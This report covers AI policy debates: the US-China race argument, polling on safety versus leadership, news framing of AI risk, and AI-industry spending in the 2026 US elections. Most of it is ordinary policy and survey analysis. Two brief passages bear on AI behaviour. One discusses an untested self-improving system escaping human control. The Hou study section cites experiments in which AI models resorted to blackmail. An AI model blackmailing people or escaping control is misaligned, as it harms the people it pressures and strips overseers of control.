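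Defenders also fear that the leading country will write the rules for everyone else. In response to Sanders's panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Some Democrats and supporters of regulation share this fear. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI". Amodei told Congress that year that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". An authoritarian government that supplied the world's AI could build surveillance and censorship into it.

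These are serious reasons to want the United States, or at least some democracy, to stay ahead. But they support buying military drones or building power stations much more directly than they support releasing AI models untested. An army that takes years to adopt new equipment loses little if testing delays a model by three months.

A three-month delay could be decisive if a developer were close to a system that rapidly improved itself. But an untested system would also be most likely to escape human control at that point. The arguments against delay and for testing are therefore both strongest then, and a legislator has to weigh the danger of falling behind against the danger of losing control.

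### How Chinese officials describe the contest

Chinese leaders say their country must master AI for itself, and they complain about being shut out of American technology. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was pursuing "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs".

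Premier Li Qiang opened a Chinese AI summit by announcing an international body to develop AI jointly, so that it would not become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". Whelan's *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development* contrasts this with Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and "is going to win it".

Abiri thinks Chinese leaders also present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, but his quotations show only that Xi wants China to be strong in AI and independent of foreign suppliers, which is competitive but not necessarily zero-sum. Transformer reports that China's main plan for using AI in its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity.

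China's public statements are limited evidence of what it intends, because a country that needs foreign chips has good reason to condemn exclusive clubs, whatever it would do if it were ahead. Its rules for its own companies are more informative. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help the industry, but they kept security assessments, strict limits on content and a requirement to register algorithms. China has thus loosened its rules to compete, as American supporters of deregulation would expect, but it has not decided that competing requires abolishing them.

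### How Americans answer when pollsters mention the race

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, completed on 20 September 2026, 73% said it was more important for the country to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in the same week, with seemingly different results. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet they also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop completely.

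In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

The poll that asked most directly about China dates from September 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 Americans. It presented five versions of the argument that "we" should build powerful AI before China does, and Vox reported that a majority rejected each one. The results are dated, since the poll came before Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in Washington.

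In one industry poll, published by the trade group TechNet (2025), 62% of respondents agreed with a statement about avoiding being "overtaken by China" and 15% disagreed.

| Poll | What it asked about | Rival named | Form of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times), September 2026 | Developing AI safely and responsibly, or staying ahead | The rest of the world | Choose one | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
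| Fox News, December 2025 | Developing AI carefully, or advancing rapidly to stay ahead | Countries like China | Choose one | 8 in 10 careful development |
| AI Policy Institute (Vox), September 2023 | Restricting how powerful AI models can become | China | A limit with a stated cost, that US companies might fall behind | 67% for, 14% against |
| CBS/YouGov (CBS News), September 2026 | Competing with China, and the pace of AI | China | Respondents could want both | Most wanted to be faster than China, and most wanted a slowdown |
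| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Being the world's leader in AI | None | Rate the importance | 43% extremely or very important |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Avoiding being "overtaken by China" | China | Agree or disagree | 62% agreed, 15% disagreed |

### Why the results need not conflict

People can want the United States to lead in AI and also want the technology to be safe. Pew and CBS let respondents express both preferences, while Reuters/Ipsos and Fox News made them choose which mattered more. Respondents who chose safety in those polls may still want the United States to lead.

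Many Americans seem to be in this position. In June, 43% told Pew Research Center that leading in AI was extremely or very important. In September, 23% told Reuters/Ipsos that staying ahead mattered more than safety, and 4% chose neither. If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least 16% of adults think leadership is extremely or very important but still put safety first. Sampling error could change this figure by several points.

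The two wishes in the CBS poll are also compatible in principle, since one is for the United States to develop AI faster than China and the other is for it to develop AI more slowly than it does today. It could do both if it is now much faster than China, or if China slows down too. But many respondents may not think the United States is ahead. Pew found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Even among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 30% put China ahead and 17% the United States, despite Trump's claims of a large lead. People who think China is ahead and won't slow down may have to give up one of the two wishes, and the CBS results don't show which one they would give up.

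The Reuters/Ipsos question makes people choose, but not quite between the options that defenders of the race have in mind. Hardly anyone opposes developing AI "safely and responsibly", and the phrase doesn't mention any drawbacks. "The rest of the world" includes Canada and Japan, so falling behind it sounds less threatening than falling behind China.

However, naming China does not seem to reverse the result. When Fox News named it, voters still chose careful development by a wide margin. The AI Policy Institute also told respondents that American companies might fall behind, and 67% accepted that risk. But none of these questions described military defeat, the outcome that defenders of the race fear most.

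Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a poll gives them, so agreement with a single statement is weaker evidence than a choice between options. TechNet's poll found that a majority agreed with the industry's concern about China, while the AI Policy Institute's poll found that a majority favoured restricting AI despite that concern. Both results could be accurate, but each suited the organisation that paid for the poll.

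The Reuters/Ipsos poll allows a rough check on how much mentioning rivals affects answers. On a separate question that did not mention other countries, 55% of respondents said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Among those who took a side, 81% favored slowing down. On the question about staying ahead, 76% of those who chose an answer put safety first. The difference is small, although the two questions also differ in other ways.

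The argument may still persuade particular groups. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and those who lean Republican said American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. The gap by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30. Politicians who talk about China are therefore likely to persuade older Republicans most.

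### What a fair test would contain

An experiment could measure how the race argument affects opinion by showing it to one randomly chosen group and not to another. No published study appears to have done this with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment came closest, but it did not vary whether a proposal would help a rival country. In their survey, political ideology had no clear effect on support for regulation, whereas Pew found a large gap between the parties on American leadership. A speaker who changes the subject from regulation to leadership might therefore divide people who would otherwise agree, but only an experiment could confirm this.

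Jungherr and colleagues found that people accept many military uses of AI under some conditions, so people might answer a survey question differently if it mentions weapons rather than companies.

A fair question would name a specific rule, say how long a delay it would cause, and give each side's best reason in similar words. For example:

*Some people want the government to require three months of independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI models. Supporters say this could prevent serious accidents and attacks. Opponents say the delay could help China to gain a military and economic lead. Do you favour or oppose the rule, or are you not sure?*

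The pollster should reverse the order of the two reasons for half the respondents. A random third of the sample could see the question without either reason, and another third could see only the reason for the rule. Comparing the group that saw only that reason with the group that saw both would show how much the China argument reduces support for the rule.

Another version of the question could add that China had agreed to the same tests and that inspectors could verify its compliance. If support for the rule then rose sharply, many of its opponents would have been objecting to the United States slowing down alone, which a verified agreement could address. If support hardly changed, they would probably have other objections, such as distrust of the government or a belief that the tests would not work.

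## How news coverage presents AI danger and what it does to readers

Until at least late 2024, news reports about AI's harms dealt mostly with jobs, inequality, misuse and bias, and rarely with human extinction. In experiments, articles about catastrophic danger made readers more negative about AI within an hour, and headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms. Researchers know much less about whether these effects last, or how such warnings affect newsrooms and legislatures.

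### What AI news is about

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed 31,252 English-language online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms in each article, and checked samples of its output against their own judgement. About 40% of the articles mentioned at least one harm. The rest mentioned only benefits or no effects.

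The table shows how many of the articles that mentioned harm covered each of four kinds. Many articles covered more than one.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
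| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The differences between countries are probably real, since most are too large to be due to chance, but the sample is lopsided. Almost two-thirds of the articles about harm came from American outlets. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

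Extinction was a minor subject of news coverage in this period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared coverage in six regions and found that the share about existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. In one of the other regions, 6.7% of coverage dealt with existential risks and 50.9% with risks to society.

Coverage of particular uses of AI can be much more positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,773 items about language models in health, including news articles, research press releases, and TikTok and Reddit posts. Their tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. Most items described single cases rather than wider consequences. When they mentioned a risk, it was usually that the model might give wrong information, and they rarely explained that it generates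 new text instead of looking up an answer. Posts on TikTok and Reddit discussed risks least.

Political communication researchers have long argued that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than their opinions on those issues, an effect called agenda-setting. It may explain some public worries about AI, but it doesn't explain the most common one. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, only about 9% of the articles on harm covered people relying too much on AI or losing their independence, the smallest share of seven categories. Yet when Pew asked Americans who saw high risks in AI to explain why, the most common answer was that it would erode human abilities and connections. Many of them had probably seen this in their own lives or their children's homework. However, Pew ran its survey eight months after the news sample ended, and coverage may have changed by then.

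### The same label can hide different stories

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. In right-wing outlets, 43.1% of articles about harm covered misuse and 25.7% covered social, economic and environmental harm. In left-wing outlets, the shares were 36.2% and 36.7%.

Many of the right-wing articles in these figures were about a fear that governments or companies would "make AI woke" or use it to suppress conservative opinion, rather than about hackers or terrorists. Left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right propaganda and false claims about voter fraud. Very few left-wing articles covered AI helping terrorists make biological weapons, the kind of misuse that worries many safety researchers.

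Articles about unsafe AI systems showed a similar split. Left-wing outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and the loss of human control. This is a little surprising, since Republicans are less likely than Democrats to tell pollsters that AI carries a high risk of extinction. But only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460, came from outlets rated as right-wing, so a few very active outlets could have shaped the result.

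Earlier studies disagree about how much an outlet's politics affects its coverage of AI. Allaham and colleagues recount that in Britain in 2018, right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. A later British study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

### Who supplies the story

The best-known count of sources in AI news dates from 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied British coverage for the report *An Industry-Led Debate*. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Almost six in ten articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives.

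There seems to be no comparable count of coverage since September 2026. Judging by that month's headlines, industry insiders still supplied much of the story, although their message had changed. Fortune and Free Press Journal based headlines on statements by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, while Outlook India and Financial Express used statements by Evan Hubinger, who still worked there. Reporters then wrote a second round of stories about Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman and Musk. But a few headlines aren't a representative sample, and they don't show who else the reporters quoted in the articles.

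O'Sullivan argues that reports of progress towards AGI often come from the companies that build the systems, and that this makes the technology seem inevitable. Once people accept that, he writes, "we stop asking whether it should be built". He offers no data on how often this happens, but it is plausible.

Suppose a company tells a reporter that its new model could speed up the search for medicines but might also help someone make a dangerous virus, and that it has built safeguards. The reporter calls a computer scientist, who doubts the safeguards will work. Both sources discuss how well the company has handled its model, but neither asks whether the company should have built it or who agreed to bear the risk. Most editors would still call the article balanced, because it contains a promise, a warning and a critic. A public health official or someone who lives near a laboratory might have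 asked those questions, but the reporter had no obvious reason to call them.

This can happen without any plan by the company. Its staff know the most about the model and may be the only people who have tested it, so a careful reporter has good reason to call them first. O'Sullivan treats the pattern as a strategy for power, but that claim needs evidence about what executives intend, which an analysis of news articles can't provide.

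Industry sources can also raise the question of whether to build, which O'Sullivan says disappears. Reporters were covering a dispute over that question when they reported on Coxon's talk of a temporary ban or the bill that Senator Sanders announced in response.

Journalists can also find harms that no company has announced. Allaham and colleagues cite investigative reporting on the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which officials using a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Reporters on both stories relied on people the software had judged, as well as those who made or used it. Future catastrophes have no victims to interview yet, so reporters covering them rely more on experts, many of whom work for developers.

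### Humanlike words and frightening articles

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the chatbot understands" because they fear such language makes people overestimate AI, trust it too much or worry about the wrong things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a computing background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each topic, one group read a version full of humanlike language and another read the same content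 without it. For example, a model might "think about" a problem in one version and "process" it in the other.

A fifth group read three texts about severe danger: a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Only the Times article came from a news organisation; the other two came from a campaign group and a developer. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the danger group.

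Humanlike language made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on AI's effect on society and on whether it would replace doctors. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This doesn't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading.

The articles about danger made readers' opinions of AI more negative. On a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view, the group's average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, as if 40 in every 100 readers had moved down one point. Confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The evidence for both changes was very strong, but the changes were moderate, at 10% and 8% of the scale's full range.

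The group's fear of losing control of AI did not clearly change, even though the articles were largely about that. This may be because the second survey, to avoid repetition, used different statements about control that were harder to accept. Before reading, participants considered whether AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, as one would expect from the change in statements.

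Comparing the danger group with the other four gets around this problem, because everyone answered the same questions:

| Outcome | Change in danger group | Average change among other readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

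By this comparison, which Hou and colleagues did not make themselves, the articles probably did increase fear of losing control. Fear was about 0.2 higher than among those who read about language models and about 0.6 higher than among those who read about recommendation systems. The table also shows that neutral explanations made people slightly more positive about AI's impact on society.

All participants answered the second survey right after reading, and the whole task took 38 minutes on average. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Participants also had to read closely enough to pass a test, whereas someone scrolling through the news may see only a headline. The experiment shows that warnings read closely in one sitting can change opinions, but it doesn't show how much ordinary news changes them.

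The results fit two earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite. Nanna Inie and colleagues found in 2024 that humanlike descriptions made no overall difference to people's trust in AI products. Risa Palm and colleagues found in 2025 that framing affected Americans' support for developing AI. An article's content seems to matter more than whether its verbs make AI sound human.

### An evening at Harvard

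People can also hear these arguments in person. At the Harvard talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares could see how the audience's views changed. At the start, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable was about 50%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience had its turn.

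Afterwards the median estimate was about 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The less people knew about the subject, the more they changed their estimates. Those who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, but only two of them changed their minds. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only at the end, so an hour of new arguments may have led some people to decide they had known less than they thought.

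Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend such a talk may also be unusually open to its argument, so the result can't show how a randomly chosen audience would respond.

The study also had no comparison group that attended a different talk. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they left because the talk had failed to persuade them, the figures overstate its effect. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study. Respondents answered anonymously, which reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it.

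### Near dangers and distant ones

Some campaigners have concluded that talk of extinction is the wrong way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has failed to produce lasting public mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and report that a test of actual messages on 1,063 people supported this.

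Their third reason fits the evidence from The Argument's poll, in which most voters who thought extinction likely did not make AI a top issue. But the researchers belong to organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. This kind of test also measures what people say after seeing a message, and most Americans already say they are concerned. It doesn't show whether a message about jobs makes anyone more likely to vote based on AI.

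Warnings of catastrophe clearly affected beliefs in both the Harvard and Prolific studies. This need not contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, who are mainly interested in action. Warnings of extinction could easily change what people believe about AI without making them much more likely to call a senator. Neither study compared these warnings with a message about near-term harm.

### The claim that extinction distracts

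Many critics make a stronger complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to these critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

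Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make an academic version of the argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that relied on machines becoming conscious. The papers seldom discussed the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such speculation harms efforts to regulate AI's existing effects, and want researchers to pay more attention to how societies use AI now.

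The argument is that attention is limited and extinction is more dramatic than a biased hiring program. If reporters, voters and legislators spend more time on extinction, they have less for the hiring program, and the people it unfairly rejects keep waiting for help.

Each step is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Extra attention to extinction could displace attention to subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who starts reading about AI because of a frightening headline might also learn about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that different worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. Experiments and records are needed to determine which effect is larger, but for several years both sides mostly argued without them.

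### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, who came from the United States and the UK according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits.

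People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This is strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from immediate harms, because the samples were large and critics of such talk would least expect this result. Hoes herself had little sympathy for extinction talk, calling it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

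She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. It could still do so under some conditions. The participants read only a few headlines rather than months of coverage. Concern is also not limited in the way that time and money are, so a reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. An editor who puts one story on the front page, however, has to move another.

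### What surveys of readers cannot settle

The distraction claim is most plausible for newsrooms and legislatures, where one subject really can displace another. Experiments on individual readers don't measure this.

News content up to 2024 offers little support for the critics' claim that extinction crowds out coverage of present harms. Existential risks accounted for less than a tenth of the coverage even in the regions that emphasised them most, while societal risks made up half of it in at least one region. However, these proportions can't show what reporters would have written if they had not covered extinction, and one front-page story about extinction may have more influence than ten short items about bias. The balance may also have changed after the warnings of September 2026.

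The evidence from governments is mixed. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain created a taskforce, later part of the AI Security Institute, to focus mainly on extreme risks. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. Bareis and colleagues also cite California's SB 1047, which critics said steered debate towards speculative threats.

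These examples show that legislators and officials paid a good deal of attention to future dangers, but not that they paid less to present harms. The executive order also dealt with fraud, privacy and bias, and the EU's AI Act regulates present uses of AI too. Some organisations that work on present harms raised more money after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In August that year the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. One grant is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the strongest version of the claim were true.

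A better test would follow the same reporters or committees over time. Researchers could count a committee's hearings on discrimination and surveillance before and after a surge of interest in extinction, and compare the change with that in a legislature without such a surge. They could also check whether the new hearings replaced other hearings on AI or hearings on unrelated subjects. Such work would need more researchers to study the media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 3.2%, or about eight, analysed news media. Human-level AI was almost absent from the empirical studies, although it is central to the argument about extinction.

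### How long the effects last

Hou and colleagues measured opinions minutes after people read the articles, and Kestin and Soares did so the same evening. Neither study can show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

Research on other political subjects suggests that the effects of a single article can last for days or weeks but usually weaken. In an experiment published in 2011, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese questioned readers again up to two weeks after they read a news article. Some of the effect remained, most clearly among people with moderate political knowledge. Readers who know very little may forget the article, while those who know a lot have more information to weigh against it.

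Opinions about AI may be fairly hard to change permanently. Annenberg found them quite stable when it questioned the same people four months later, and AP-NORC's late-September poll showed little sign that the heavy coverage of the summer and early autumn had increased worry. But many people may have missed that coverage, and those most likely to respond to a warning may already have been worried.

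### When people hear the other side

Most framing experiments show participants one message and no reply, but news readers in September 2026 could see Amodei's call for a slower pace and, within a couple of days, President Trump's claim that such fears were a hoax that would help China.

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competition between messages changed the influence of framing but did not remove it. How convincing people found an argument mattered more than how often they heard it, so repeating a weak argument did little. In later work, they found that when competing messages arrive at different times, most people give more weight to the latest one. But people who form a firm opinion when they first hear about an issue are more likely to keep it.

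For AI, this suggests that a warning will have less effect in public debate than in an experiment where nobody answers it, and that the last convincing message before an election could matter more than months of earlier coverage. It also gives some reason to think that early warnings matter for people who are only now forming a view. At Harvard, the newcomers changed their estimates most even though Kestin, the moderator, had put counterarguments to Soares. But a committed critic trying to win the debate might have moved the same audience the other way.

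## What voters and industry money did in the 2026 US elections

Americans voted against data centres almost everywhere they had the chance in November 2026, but there is little evidence that fear of AI itself decided who won seats in Congress. Two networks of political groups, funded largely by people who profit from AI, together spent more than $100 million. Democrats won so widely that it is hard to find a race that AI money or AI policy clearly decided.

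### The two networks

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs mostly buy their own advertisements for or against a candidate.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

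Public First, which wants stricter rules, began a few months later to counter it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections. The condition may have had little effect, since a gift that pays for a group's other work can free the rest of its money for campaigning.

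NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI", and their main donors disagree about the rules rather than about whether to build the technology. This was therefore not really a contest between the AI industry and its opponents. Guardrails Alliance, a labour-backed super PAC that started in June, comes closer to representing outside critics, but it was a smaller force.

### Why the win rates mislead

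Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect.

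White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes backing near-certain winners as a deliberate strategy that the cryptocurrency industry used before the AI industry did. In 2024, a cryptocurrency advocacy group endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning. Such endorsements improve the group's record and can earn it some goodwill.

A winning candidate may not support the network's agenda either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Still, a donor who mainly wants to block or weaken bills may only need legislators to listen, not agree.

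Contested races are a better test of what the money did, but Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The table shows some of the closer primaries and general elections in which AI groups spent money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two networks.

| Race | AI group and approximate spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
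|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | Public First, $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future, $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
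| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |

Party predicts these results better than the source of the money does. The only Democrat won, and five of the six Republicans lost, including one whom Public First had backed. These results are therefore not evidence that voters punished candidates for supporting lighter regulation.

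White's most striking figures also need care, because they combine AI and cryptocurrency money. She finds that the side this money backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, at a cost of $74.7 million. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million in one of those races, the Ohio Senate contest, so the total is very limited evidence about AI.

### Alex Bores in New York

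Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional district in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined amount slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of the two groups' total primary spending.

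Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. The side with more money did not win. Many voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

The defeat could still influence other politicians. A state legislator considering writing an AI law now knows it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the network had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

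If that was the aim, it partly backfired. The race mobilized AI safety advocates, and Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

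### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the AI industry's largest bet in a competitive general election. She took 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Miller and colleagues point out that Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Reports disagree about how much AI groups spent on her, partly because they count different committees:

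| Source | Amount | Whose spending it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | $4.8 million | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future |
| Miller and colleagues | $4.8 million | Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, through two campaign arms |
| NDTV Profit | More than $4.1 million | The Leading the Future network |
| White | Nearly $4.1 million | All AI money, from the primary runoff onwards |
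| Daily Caller News Foundation | Over $2 million | American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, alone |

These figures probably overlap, so adding them together could count some spending twice. The higher ones may include spending from the last days of the campaign that the lower ones omit.

Public First's leader, Brad Carson, concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you", but he runs the rival network and has an interest in that reading. Andrews also campaigned on many other issues, including children's online safety and phone-free schools. A Republican could evidently lose a safe seat in 2026 without becoming known as the AI industry's candidate. Senator Roger Marshall also lost in Kansas, another state that usually elects Republicans, and White found only $81,000 of AI spending on his behalf.

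Graham lost despite the money, and it is hard to tell whether the money hurt her. It might have lost her votes by confirming her opponent's nickname for her, or it might have reduced her margin of defeat.

### How important voters said AI was

The NBC News exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted or had voted early, found that two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The finding that most encouraged campaigners was that 56% called AI a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their choice for Congress.

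Reports differ on what "the issue" in the question was. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives it as AI and data centers, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) as AI data centers, and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) as data centers alone. If voters heard either of the last two versions, the 56% doesn't measure concern about AI in general.

Polls that made voters choose among issues found much smaller numbers, as Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also reports:

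| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll (Lundry) | Importance to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |
| AP Voter Poll (Lundry) | Importance to the vote | About 1 in 4 called AI data centres crucial |
| NBC poll, October (Reason) | Most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| TrueDot, October (Lundry) | Most important issue in the vote | 3% named data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
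| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | What drove the vote | 1% named AI, the lowest of all the options |

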